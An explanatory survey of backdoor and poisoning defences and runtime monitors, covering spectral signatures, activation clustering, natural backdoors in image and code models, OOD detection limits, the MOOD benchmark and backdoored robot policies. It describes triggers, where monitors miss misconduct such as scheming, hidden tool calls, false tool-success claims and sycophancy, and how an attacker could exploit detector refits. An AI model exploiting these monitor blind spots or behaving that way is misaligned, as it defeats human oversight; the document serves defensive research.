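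The procedure removes the highest-scoring images from every class, whether or not that class contains poison. With ten classes and an estimate of 250 poisoned images, it discards 3,750 images. If the attacker targeted one class, at least 3,500 of those are clean. Removing them did little harm here, since accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92 and 93 per cent, but most of the discarded images were unusual rather than poisoned.

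### Why the smaller group scores higher

A simple calculation shows how the score depends on the size of each group. Suppose the clean and poisoned activations each have a variance of 1 in every direction, and their means are 10 apart. If a share p of the class is poisoned, the overall mean lies 10p from the clean mean and 10(1 − p) from the poisoned mean. The variance along the line between the means is 1 + 100p(1 − p), which is greater than 1, so v points along that line. The expected score of each group is its own variance plus the square of its distance from the overall mean:

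clean: 1 + (10p)²

poisoned: 1 + (10(1 − p))²

| Share of the class poisoned | Expected score, poisoned | Expected score, clean | Group with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.25 | 1.25 | Poisoned |
| 50% | 26 | 26 | Neither |
| 90% | 2 | 82 | Clean |

If 90 per cent of a class were poisoned, the method would remove clean examples and keep the poisoned ones. The poisoned examples would be just as wrongly labelled as at 5 per cent, and the two groups would be just as far apart. An attacker would have little reason to poison nine tenths of a class, but a careless labelling contractor could produce the same mixture by accident. Tran and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the poisoned share to be below one half, so they assume that the faulty group is the smaller one.

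Poisoned examples can also be too rare to find. They add 100p(1 − p) to the variance along the line between the means, which is 4.75 when p is 5 per cent but only 0.99 when p is 1 per cent. Suppose that both groups also have a variance of 3 along some unrelated direction, perhaps because the photographs range from close-ups to distant shots. At 5 per cent, the variance is still greatest along the line between the means, at 5.75. At 1 per cent, the variance along that line is only 1.99, so v points in the unrelated direction instead, and clean and poisoned examples both score 3 on average.

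This is a practical problem because attacks can succeed with very few poisoned examples. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) cites an effective attack on web-scale data that used about 100. If those 100 were in a class of a million, the condition in Tran and colleagues' proof would require the means of the clean and poisoned examples' representations to be about 245 standard deviations apart.

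One response is to score examples along several of the highest-variance directions. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tried this on models that summarise computer code. They hid a trigger in the code, such as a line that does nothing or a set of renamed variables, which made the model output a fixed sentence about loading safely from disk. Without a defence, every attack succeeded every time, even at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent.

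At that rate, attacks succeeded on average 98 per cent of the time when the score used one to three directions, but 11 per cent when it used ten or more. This fits the calculation above, since rare poison may not produce any of the top few directions. At 5 and 10 per cent poison, using fewer directions gave slightly better average results, but the margins of error overlapped widely.

Le and colleagues also compared the usual settings with 27 alternatives in nine attack scenarios. In five scenarios, at least one alternative let fewer attacks succeed. In the most extreme case, the best settings cut the attack success rate from 100 per cent to 4.3 per cent. In another scenario, the rate was 99 per cent even with the best settings. Choosing the best settings required knowing the attack, but a real defender usually knows neither the trigger nor the poisoning rate.

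Recall, the share of poisoned examples removed, was a poor predictor of whether the backdoor survived. Its rank correlation with the success of the defence was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining examples that were clean. One reason may be that recall doesn't measure how many poisoned examples remain. In a set of 10,000 examples, removing 90 per cent of 1,000 poisoned ones leaves 100, while removing half of 100 leaves 50.

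SPECTRE, a defence from 2021, first tries to cancel the natural variation. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples with methods that a minority of poisoned examples cannot distort much, then rescales the activations so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the example above, the variance along the unrelated direction would shrink from 3 to about 1. The variance along the line between the means would stay at 1.99, making that line the top direction even with 1 per cent poison.

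SPECTRE then computes a *quantum entropy score*, which sums an example's squared shifts, giving exponentially more weight to directions that still have extra variance. When the parameter that controls this weighting is zero, every direction counts equally and the score is a squared Mahalanobis distance. At very high values, only the top direction matters, as with spectral signatures. SPECTRE still needs most examples to be clean, because otherwise it would rescale the data to fit the poison.

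The extra steps do not always help. Khaddaj and colleagues compared several defences on CIFAR-10, measuring how often the retrained network correctly classified images containing the trigger. SPECTRE did worse than spectral signatures on all six attacks for which they report its results.

### Splitting each class in two

Activation clustering is based on the idea that a network gives poisoned and genuine examples the same label for different reasons. It recognises a real speed-limit sign by its usual features, but it labels the altered stop sign a speed limit because it detects both a stop sign and a note. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to show in the activations.

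Activation clustering trains a network on the suspect data, records the activations at its last hidden layer, and groups them by class. It then reduces each activation to ten numbers, because distances become less informative in high dimensions. Finally, it splits each class into two clusters with *k-means*, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres (here two) and moves the centres until the groups settle.

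On handwritten digits with 10 per cent poison, the two clusters matched the clean and poisoned groups with 99.97 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.6 per cent for clusters of the raw images. Chen and colleagues also tested whether natural variety within a class would make the method less accurate. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6, and the accuracy was still 99.9 per cent. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of pets, and their method still removed every poisoned car image from it.

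Chen and colleagues suggest that the network had no reason to learn differences within the merged class, but had to distinguish that class from the one the poison came from. Clustering therefore depends on which differences the network had to learn in training, as well as on how varied the images are. However, each subgroup in these tests made up a large part of its class, so the tests show little about a small group of genuine but unusual examples.

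K-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so someone has to decide whether either is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three tests for this.

The *relative-size* test treats a cluster as poisoned if it is smaller than the largest share of a class that an attacker could plausibly poison. Clean classes tended to split more evenly. The *silhouette score* measures how well separated the clusters are by comparing each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other. A high score suggests that the class really contains two groups, and the engineer then treats the smaller one as poisoned.

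In *exclusionary reclassification*, the engineer trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. The engineer divides the number that receive the label they had in the training data by the number that receive the most common other label, and treats the cluster as poisoned if the ratio is below 1. If the cluster consists of stop signs with notes on them that were labelled as speed limits, the new network will probably classify them as stop signs, because it was never trained on the wrong labels.

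The tests can disagree, as these results from Chen and colleagues show.

| Class | Smaller cluster | Silhouette score | Reclassification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 4, 15% poisoned | 15% | 0.22 | 0 |
| Digit 4, clean | 30% | 0.09 | 15.47 |
| Warning signs, 30% poisoned | 29% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Warning signs, clean | 45% | 0.09 | 5.83 |

The smaller cluster made up 29 per cent of the poisoned warning signs and 30 per cent of the clean 4s, so a threshold on relative size can barely separate them. An engineer who allowed for 33 per cent poison, the highest rate in the experiments, would wrongly flag the clean 4s. The silhouette score was 0.09 for both. Reclassification separated them easily, and Chen and colleagues judged it the best of the three tests.

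Reclassification is much closer to a test of failure than the relative-size test, which measures only how rare a cluster is. Reclassification checks whether a cluster's labels agree with what a network learns from the rest of the data, and it can identify poisoned examples even when they make up most of a class. If nine tenths of the images labelled "speed limit" were stop signs with notes on them, a network trained without those images could still learn what a stop sign looks like from the correctly labelled ones.

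The result still depends on the other training examples, so a correctly labeled but unusual cluster could fail. Suppose all the old yellow stop signs in a dataset fall into one cluster. A network trained without that cluster might classify them as warning signs, and the ratio would fall below 1 even though every label was right. Chen and colleagues did not test this kind of case. Their clean clusters were large parts of their classes, so removing one left plenty of similar examples.

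The near-perfect clustering results also depend on the trigger being obvious enough. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean activations do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. In the comparison by Khaddaj and colleagues, activation clustering did not help against one attack that changed the labels of 1.5 per cent of the training set. The network classified 19.9 per cent of triggered images correctly with no defence, 19.7 per cent with activation clustering and only 31.0 per cent with spectral signatures.

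### A trigger is also a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that these failures reflect a more basic problem, which is that nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. To illustrate, they pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the label "cat" unchanged. A network trained on the altered photographs became more likely to classify other things as cats when they had a hat on. Yet every label is correct, and a dataset could contain such photographs without any attack. Reclassification would probably pass them too, because they do show cats.

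An attacker may not need to alter the training set. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the photograph "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which antlers made CIFAR-10 networks more likely to predict "deer". A method that flags every pattern with this kind of effect would also flag legitimate features.

Every defence therefore has to make some assumption. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean activations are separable, and an attacker who knows this can design poison that violates the assumption. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that the poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean ones. A defence can also get the information it needs from a set of trusted examples. Keenan and colleagues do this by measuring how far an output can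 be attributed to those examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. They define a feature φ as any property that an input either has or lacks. Let g_φ(k) be a network's average output on inputs with that feature, such as its margin in favour of their given label, when k of its training examples have the feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

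s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature in the same number of training examples. Their justification is that a backdoor is useful only if the poisoned examples greatly change the network's output. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one first.

To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set. For each image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output from which examples were in its training subset. Each poisoned example makes the networks more confident of the attacker's label for the others, and the formulas capture this influence. A search algorithm looks for the group of examples with the strongest mutual influence, and the engineer removes the examples that appear most often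 in its results. If the assumption holds and the formulas are accurate enough, the exact solution is the poisoned group. The algorithm finds only an approximate solution, because an exact search would take far too long.

After removal and retraining, networks correctly classified 83 to 85 per cent of triggered images in each of the eight attacks. With spectral signatures, this share ranged from 13 to 86 per cent. One older defence, which also relies on how examples affect the network's behaviour, did slightly better in six of the eight attacks but fell to 71 per cent in another.

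Different amounts of poison may explain part of the gap. Tran and colleagues report the poison as a percentage of one class, whereas Khaddaj and colleagues report it as a percentage of the whole training set. If all the poisoned images get the same label, 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 makes up about a third of that class, so the poison is no longer a small minority.

The new assumption also failed in one attack with 5 per cent poison. Even random halves of the training set contained so many poisoned images that one more made almost no difference, so the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. Predicted strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.609. Training the networks on random subsets of 30 per cent instead raised the AUROC to 0.993. The method therefore depends on frequency too, since a backdoor can seem weak because so many examples support it.

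A strong feature does not necessarily indicate a malfunction either. Khaddaj and colleagues use a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because adding one photograph of it quickly improves accuracy on that breed. In a clean dataset, such a breed might be the strongest feature, and the method would then remove the photographs most useful for training the network.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

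A *natural backdoor* is a pattern that reliably switches the answer of a network trained on clean data. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) give an example from a clean ImageNet classifier in *EX-RAY*. Pasting a 25-by-25-pixel patch with features like a junco's eyes and beak onto photographs of hummingbirds made the network misclassify 78 per cent of them as juncos.

Natural backdoors cause false alarms in programs that scan finished models by searching for small triggers. In one round of a scanning competition, up to 40 per cent of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. When Liu and colleagues let a leading scanner look for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the clean models.

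One method reduces the scanner's false alarms by checking which internal features a trigger uses. For two classes such as hummingbird and junco, it finds a small set of units whose activations can be swapped between the classes to reverse the network's answers. It then finds the units that distinguish hummingbirds with the trigger from hummingbirds without it. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger works through the ordinary differences between the birds, and the method classifies it as natural. This removed between 78 and 100 per cent of these false alarms, but the rate of missed backdoors rose by up to 30 per cent.

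A "false alarm" here means a model that nobody attacked, though it still mislabels the hummingbird with the patch. The cause of the failure affects what to do next, because Liu and colleagues found planted backdoors easier to remove than natural ones. A natural backdoor may call for better training data.

Activation clustering does not reliably detect natural backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compares silhouette scores for sets of clean images with scores for sets that also contain images with natural triggers. The scores overlapped, and many of the highest, which should indicate poison, came from clean sets.

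Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, found the same problem in models that process code. In one case, renaming a variable from "id" to "jupyter_eid" changed a model's summary of a function from closing an item to opening a project. The team compared natural triggers in a clean model with planted triggers in a poisoned one. In the last layer, planted triggers moved activations by 7.82 on average and produced a separate cluster, while natural triggers moved them by 2.82 and left them mixed with ordinary activations. In the first layer, natural triggers moved activations more, by an average of 0.97 compared with 0.34 for planted triggers.

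Biases in the training data were one cause. For code search, one effective trigger contained the word "filename", which occurs in 9,218 examples, or 3.7 per cent of the dataset. The word was unusually strongly associated with one of the researchers' target search terms, and removing it made the trigger much weaker. A model that relies too heavily on such a word has a fault, but the examples it learned the fault from are neither mislabelled nor especially rare.

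Chen, Sun and colleagues also used activation clustering to filter the training data of three models that detect defects in code. The success rate of natural triggers fell from 37.7 to 23.6 per cent for one model and from 68.1 to 28.7 per cent for another, but rose from 6.4 to 11.9 per cent for the third. The training data contained no planted poison, so any benefit came from discarding legitimate examples.

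Another defence searched for triggers by testing which inserted names changed a model's answers, then trained the model to ignore those names. This reduced the success rates to 1.9, 1.2 and 5.7 per cent respectively. The defence works only on triggers that the search finds, but the search tests directly for wrong answers, regardless of how common the words that cause them are.

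## What happens when an input is new but harmless?

A running system will receive inputs that are new but harmless, and a monitor that detects new inputs better would still flag them. Guérin and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would discard valid predictions and accept wrong ones.

### What a perfect OOD detector gets wrong

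A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags every input from outside the training distribution and nothing from inside it. It therefore discards correct answers when the model handles a new kind of input correctly, which reduces the system's *availability*. It also lets through the model's mistakes on familiar kinds of input, making the system less safe.

It is also unclear where the distribution ends. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs by increasing amounts. A ResNet classified 93.7 per cent of the originals correctly, 80.4 per cent at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2 per cent at 3 and 37.9 per cent at 4. These figures don't show where a photograph becomes out-of-distribution, so whoever builds the test has to choose a point.

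Suppose an engineer counts everything at factor 2 as OOD and runs a perfect OOD detector on the 10,000 originals and their 10,000 brightened copies. The detector flags all the copies, although the network classifies 8,040 of them correctly. It passes all the originals, including the 630 that the network misclassifies. It therefore catches 76 per cent of the network's errors, but only about 20 per cent of the images it flags are misclassified.

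Guérin and colleagues recommend judging detectors by whether they reject wrong predictions, a task they call *out-of-model-scope* detection. This changes only how the detectors are tested. It is easy to apply to image classifiers because the network's predictions can be checked against the labels on the test photographs.

To see how much the choice of test matters, they paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with nine kinds of OOD data: three datasets of unfamiliar classes, three distortions such as blur, and three adversarial attacks. With two networks for each dataset, this gave 54 scenarios. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by looking up which dataset each image came from. In at least half of the scenarios with unfamiliar classes, this detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors. It missed more when the OOD data were distorted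 or adversarial images.

All of the perfect detector's flags on unfamiliar classes were correct, because a network that can answer only "cat" or "dog" cannot be right about a frog. Much of the research on OOD detection uses unfamiliar classes, and these tests can't be used to measure how a detector handles harmless novelty because they contain none. The network could still be right about the distorted and adversarial images, and many of the perfect detector's flags on those were wrong.

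The choice of test also affected which of six real monitors looked best. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the reference activations and flags anything outside them. It clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for OOD images.

### Unfamiliar misconduct and harmless Swahili

Language models are harder to test this way because a conversation has no single correct label, and because commercial safety classifiers were trained on so much misconduct that it is hard to tell what is new to them. Feng and colleagues avoided the second problem by training their own guard models. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has a training set of 85,164 conversations. They took prompts from an existing public collection, had a language model write replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had another judge which conversations were safe.

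This training set left out seven kinds of misconduct, which were used as tests. A language model checked samples of the data for each kind and flagged few examples in the training set, most of which were false positives. The table gives recall for the guard built on Gemma 2 9B, with the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations. The last column adds the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's final activation.

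| Test set | What the assistant does | Guard alone | Guard and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Missing tools | Claims that a failed or non-existent tool worked | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | Secretly uses a tool, for example to send user data to a third party | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 0.0% | 1.8% |
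| Scheming | Plans harm in its private reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user towards harmful actions | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | Gives the kinds of harmful reply found in training | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Average | | 38.8% | 44.8% |

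The distance improved recall on every kind of misconduct. The published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which both monitors usually caught. Over the seven new kinds alone, the distance raised average recall from 31.3 to 38.1 per cent. The exact gain is uncertain because an appendix table gives 43.1 per cent instead of 44.8 for the same monitor and threshold. The gain also depends on the threshold. When 2 per cent false positives were allowed, the distance raised average recall from 44.1 to 56.3 per cent, but at 0.5 per cent the rise was only from 33.7 to 34.9.

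Adding the distance raised the share of harmless Swahili chats flagged from zero to 98.4 per cent. These chats were machine translations of 500 safe conversations from the familiar test set. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the distance detector's reference data, the false positive rate fell to 7.6 per cent and average recall stayed at 44.8 per cent.

Other ways of detecting novelty caused far fewer false alarms on Swahili. One was *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts the words of a conversation. Adding it to the guard gave an average recall of 43.1 per cent and flagged 10.9 per cent of the Swahili conversations. Another was to ask a language model how certain it was that the assistant had behaved well, which gave 41.2 per cent recall and flagged only 1.1 per cent of the Swahili. Most of the Swahili false alarms therefore came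 from measuring novelty by activation distance.

Feng and colleagues used their plot of activations from a guard built on Qwen2.5-32B to examine why the distance helped more with some kinds of misconduct than others. In the plot, familiar conversations formed a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations fell near the line, and adding the distance increased recall on them by only a small proportion. Insecure-code and tool-call conversations lay far from the line, and recall on them increased by the largest proportions.

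Those proportions can mislead because the starting values were so low. For this model, recall on missing tools rose sixfold, but only from 0.6 to 3.6 per cent. Recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0 to 54.2 per cent, a much larger gain in conversations caught. A conversation could evidently look unusual on the plot without being flagged, perhaps partly because Feng and colleagues limited the weight on the distance so that it would not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations.

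Labelled examples of other misconduct helped more than the distance did. Feng and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter guard on six of the seven kinds and tested it on the seventh, leaving out each kind in turn. It caught 30.7 per cent of the missing-tool cases, 40.7 per cent of the hidden tool calls and only 1.9 per cent of the insecure code, with an average of 51.8 per cent over the seven kinds. Part of the gain came from similarities between the test sets, especially the two about tools, so a developer with no examples resembling the next failure would gain less.

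### How many flags would be correct?

The effect on reviewers depends on how common each kind of conversation is. Suppose that out of 10,000 conversations, 9,800 are familiar and safe, 100 are safe and in Swahili, and 100 are misaligned, with the misaligned ones drawn equally from the eight unsafe test sets so the published averages apply. The table shows the expected number of flags in each group.

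| Monitor | Familiar, safe | Swahili, safe | Misaligned | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 98 | 0 | 38.8 | 28% |
| Guard and distance | 98 | 98.4 | 44.8 | 19% |
| Guard and distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 98 | 7.6 | 44.8 | 30% |
| Guard and perplexity | 98 | 10.9 | 43.1 | 28% |

Adding the distance catches six more misaligned conversations but causes about 98 more false alarms, or roughly 16 for each extra catch. After the refit, it causes between one and two false alarms for each extra catch. A developer worried about catastrophic failures might accept even 16, but that many would be hard to justify if each flag blocked a user's answer.

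The results get worse as harmless novelty becomes more common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations were safe and in Swahili, and 8,900 were safe and familiar, the guard alone would be correct in about 30 per cent of its flags. Adding the distance would lower that share to 4 per cent, and refitting would bring it to 21 per cent, still below the guard alone. The threshold would nevertheless meet its 1 per cent target on familiar conversations throughout.

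Tuning the threshold on a mixture of familiar and new examples can instead produce a monitor that rejects everything. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) at first chose thresholds for image monitors by maximising the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. In 116 of 864 experiments, the chosen threshold rejected every test image. They attribute this to the imbalance between right and wrong predictions in many of the tuning sets. If 90 per cent of the predictions in a tuning set are wrong, a monitor that rejects everything has a recall of 100 per cent and 90 per cent of its flags are correct, which gives an F1 score of about 0.95. Rejecting every input, including the harmless ones, will therefore score well when a monitor is tuned mostly on harmful novelty.

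### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

A robot also gets new but harmless inputs whenever somebody gives it a new job. *TMT* (2026) tests whether detectors can distinguish these inputs from ones that trigger a backdoor. It uses *vision-language-action* policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The experiments include three attacks. In BadVLA, a white patch makes the robot fail its task. In GoBA, a "toxic box" in the scene makes the robot carry off the box instead of the objects the user asked for. In DropVLA, a red dot and the word "carefully" together make the robot open its gripper.

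The main test used ten simulated tasks, such as putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket. The researchers fitted each detector on trigger-free runs from three tasks and tested it on runs from other tasks. The harmless and hijacked test runs were therefore both new to the detector, and only the trigger distinguished them.

Their own detector, also called TMT, has two parts. One models the activations that enter the network's main stack of layers. The other learns how each layer normally changes its input. If H_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ, the change to the next layer is

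Δ_ℓ = (H_{ℓ+1} − H_ℓ) / σ_ℓ

where σ_ℓ is a fixed scale for that layer. A small network predicts Δ_ℓ from H_ℓ, and large errors count as anomalous. The detector raises an alarm if either part exceeds its threshold. The idea behind the second part is that a new task may produce new activations while the layers still transform them in the usual way.

Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of hijacked runs detected, then the percentage of harmless runs rejected. The first three pairs are for unfamiliar tasks, and the last is for a separate test whose reference data covered all the tasks.

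| Detector | What it scores | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA | GoBA, all tasks in reference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Response to altered inputs | 22.6 / 0 | 4.0 / 0 | 0.8 / 2.0 | 80.4 / 3.0 |
| TeCo | Response to corrupted images | 0.6 / 7.7 | 5.7 / 0.9 | 6.0 / 1.6 | 68.0 / 49.8 |
| DeDe | Reconstruction error | 0.6 / 3.4 | 2.0 / 6.9 | 0 / 0 | 66.8 / 5.0 |
| DUP-MS | Mahalanobis distance and changes between layers | 0 / 0.3 | 4.9 / 0 | 1.6 / 2.0 | 99.2 / 62.8 |
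| TrustVLA | Uncertainty in internal representations | 100 / 0.6 | 18.0 / 50.9 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 18.6 / 22.2 |
| Deep SVDD | Distance from a learned centre | 0 / 43.7 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 20.0 / 16.8 | 61.8 / 4.0 |
| RND | Error in predicting random features of the robot's state | 1.4 / 8.6 | 0.6 / 37.4 | 16.8 / 30.4 | 85.8 / 3.4 |
| ReDiffuser | Confidence based on RND | 100 / 4.0 | 15.1 / 0.3 | 22.8 / 0 | 69.0 / 4.4 |
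| LogpZO | Fit to a flow model of observations | 0 / 2.9 | 0.3 / 41.4 | 10.0 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 11.6 |
| FIPER | RND applied to the policy's embeddings | 0 / 1.7 | 5.1 / 1.1 | 26.0 / 0 | 69.6 / 3.8 |
| TMT | Incoming activations and changes between layers | 100 / 0.6 | 83.4 / 8.6 | 73.6 / 0 | 95.4 / 0.6 |

GoBA was especially difficult to detect because the hijacked robot still approaches an object, grasps it and carries it away as it normally would, but picks the wrong object. On unfamiliar tasks, RND had an AUROC of 0.189 for this attack, so the harmless run looked more anomalous than the hijacked one in about four out of five pairs. When the reference data included all the tasks, its AUROC was 0.972.

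Deep SVDD flagged 42.9 per cent of the hijacked runs and 42.9 per cent of the harmless ones. That is three sevenths, and there were seven unfamiliar tasks, so the detector may have flagged every run on three of them and none on the other four, whatever the robot did.

Part of TMT's method was also vulnerable to new tasks. When the researchers used only the part that models incoming activations, detection of GoBA fell from 95.4 per cent when the reference data included all the tasks to 0.57 per cent on unfamiliar tasks. With the part that models changes between layers, detection fell only from 88.8 to 83.4 per cent, but false rejections rose from 0.2 to 7.4 per cent.

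That success on unfamiliar tasks depended on first catching an attack on a familiar one. The detector starts by monitoring further runs of familiar tasks. When both of its parts flag a run as suspicious, it picks the layer where that run deviated most and monitors that layer from then on. Nobody has to label the run as an attack. The paper also describes the comparison with the baselines as *post hoc*, meaning that it was not planned in advance, which makes the detector's lead less certain.

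On a real robot arm, the researchers fitted the detectors on two tasks and tested them on two others, with 30 runs for each test task. TMT detected every GoBA attack and rejected no harmless runs. RND did equally well, despite its poor results in simulation. DUP-MS also detected every attack but rejected two thirds of the harmless runs. A detector's performance on one set of unfamiliar tasks is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on another.

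In these tests, "harmless" means only that no trigger was present. The simulated policies failed at 5 or 6 per cent of their tasks even without one. If a detector flagged a run because the robot was about to drop the soup, that would be counted as a false rejection.

### Do new inputs deserve review anyway?

One defence of these detectors is that a new input deserves caution even if the model turns out to handle it well, because nobody had shown beforehand that it would. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, build this idea into a monitoring scheme for aircraft that detect runways from camera images. One monitor checks whether the aircraft is within its specified operating conditions, such as weather or time of day. A second, for OOD detection, flags images unlike the training data, and a third detects signs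 that the model itself is failing. OOD detection therefore has a separate purpose in this scheme, whereas Guérin, a co-author of the 2026 paper, had treated it in his 2022 paper as a stand-in for detecting errors.

Dario and colleagues call unfamiliar images "threats" because they can cause failures, but acknowledge that a model may handle them well. The European aviation regulator asks for monitoring of out-of-distribution inputs. After an alert, handing control to the pilot could be the right response even if the model's prediction turns out to be correct.

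The Swahili flags look more reasonable by this standard. Feng and colleagues trained their guard on English prompts, so its "safe" ratings for Swahili were untested, even though they happened to be right. A developer could reasonably want to know that people had started using the system in a new language. But one notice would be enough, and the monitor flagged nearly every conversation. Treating each flag as suspected misconduct would also make little sense.

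Some new inputs don't warrant even a notice. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. A model receives two numbers, both usually close to zero, and the correct label depends almost entirely on whether the first is positive. It is then given the input (1, 1000). If the numbers are medical readings, a value of 1,000 is alarming even though it has no bearing on the label. If the second number is the temperature on a distant planet, the model is right to ignore it. The training data are the same in both cases, so deciding whether to raise an alarm requires knowing what the numbers measure, which a detector cannot learn from the data.

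The value of 1,000 may not reach the layer where the detector looks, because training can discard information the classifier does not need. Van Amersfoort and colleagues train the network with a penalty that makes it respond to changes in its input. They warn that this can make classification harder, because the network must then represent changes irrelevant to its task.

### Adding harmless cases to the reference data

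Feng and colleagues argue that developers can reduce false alarms by checking anomalies and adding the harmless ones to the training data, after which they are no longer anomalous. Their Swahili result shows that this can take only a few examples. A simple calculation shows why so few can have such a large effect on a Mahalanobis detector.

Suppose that 10,000 reference activations have a variance of 1 along some direction and that Swahili conversations lie 100 standard deviations out along it. That direction alone gives each Swahili conversation a squared distance of 10,000. If an engineer adds 20 of them to the reference data, they make up 0.2 per cent of the total but raise the variance along that direction to about 21, because they are so far out. The squared distance of a new Swahili conversation then falls to about 480.

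A harmful conversation in Swahili would receive the same reduction, because the calculation depends on the language, not on what the assistant does. Feng and colleagues report that recall stayed at 44.8 per cent after the refit, but they did not test misaligned Swahili conversations. The refitted detector could therefore have become worse at catching them without any change in the published recall. The guard would then have to catch them, and nobody measured how well it detects harm in Swahili.

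The refit also needs someone to decide which cases are harmless. In the experiment this was easy, because the Swahili conversations were translations of ones already judged safe in English. A developer who finds 20 unfamiliar conversations in real traffic needs a reviewer who reads the language and can recognise subtle misconduct in it. If the reviewer accepts a harmful conversation by mistake, the detector will treat similar ones as more normal. An attacker could also send many harmless messages in an unusual format, wait for the developer to accept them, and then use the format for an attack.

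Guérin and colleagues instead removed cases the model had got wrong from the reference data. Their ResNet misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and many of these had outlying activations that widened the range that counted as normal. Across the 54 scenarios, removing the misclassified images from each training set raised the average error recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77. The share of flags that were correct stayed at 0.68 after rounding, although a statistical test showed a slight decline.

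More reference data did not always reduce false alarms in the robot experiments. When the reference data included all the tasks, RND's false alarm rate on GoBA fell from 37.4 to 3.4 per cent, but DUP-MS's rose from zero to 62.8 per cent and TeCo's from 0.9 to 49.8 per cent. DUP-MS and TeCo also detected far more attacks, so they had become more sensitive overall. A developer would have to measure false alarms again after each refit.

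It is also doubtful that one translated dataset can represent harmless novelty in general. The translations kept the topics and replies of familiar conversations and changed only the language. The 20 added examples also came from the same kind of source as the test conversations. People writing directly in Swahili may use slang or mix in English, and Feng and colleagues did not test whether the refit would cover that.

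For other kinds of novelty, 98.4 per cent is probably too pessimistic. The same monitor flagged very few of the conversations with lies about failed tools or insecure code, so it would probably pass most honest conversations of those kinds too. Image detectors are similarly uneven. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) tested recent methods on five types of distribution shift and found them good at detecting new classes but inconsistent on the other types. A developer therefore needs false positive rates for several kinds of harmless novelty, and a rare kind may never supply the 20 examples a refit requires.

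## What happens when a harmful computation looks ordinary?

Some failures produce activations that resemble normal ones. A detector cannot catch such a *typical fault* without also flagging many acceptable cases. Feng and colleagues' monitor missed nearly all the insecure code and false claims about tools. Most detectors also missed robots that made their usual movements with the wrong object.

A fault can look typical for at least four reasons. It may be common in the reference data, or the network may never have learned the distinction that would reveal it. The difference may be too small or too brief to affect the score. Or every step of the computation may be ordinary, and only its goal is wrong.

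### Faults in the reference data

If a fault is common in the reference data, even a perfect ranking can miss most of it. Suppose that 5 per cent of the reference examples are faulty, and an engineer who doesn't know this sets the threshold so that 1 per cent of all the examples exceed it. At best, every faulty example scores above every sound one. The AUROC is then 1 and every flag is correct, but four fifths of the faulty examples still pass. In general, if the threshold flags a share α of the data and a share q of the data is faulty, then

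recall ≤ α/q

This limit follows from the threshold alone, so it applies to any score. Real detectors will usually do worse, because fitting them to faulty examples also lowers the scores of similar faults. When most of a class is poisoned, the spectral signatures method removes the clean examples instead of the poisoned ones.

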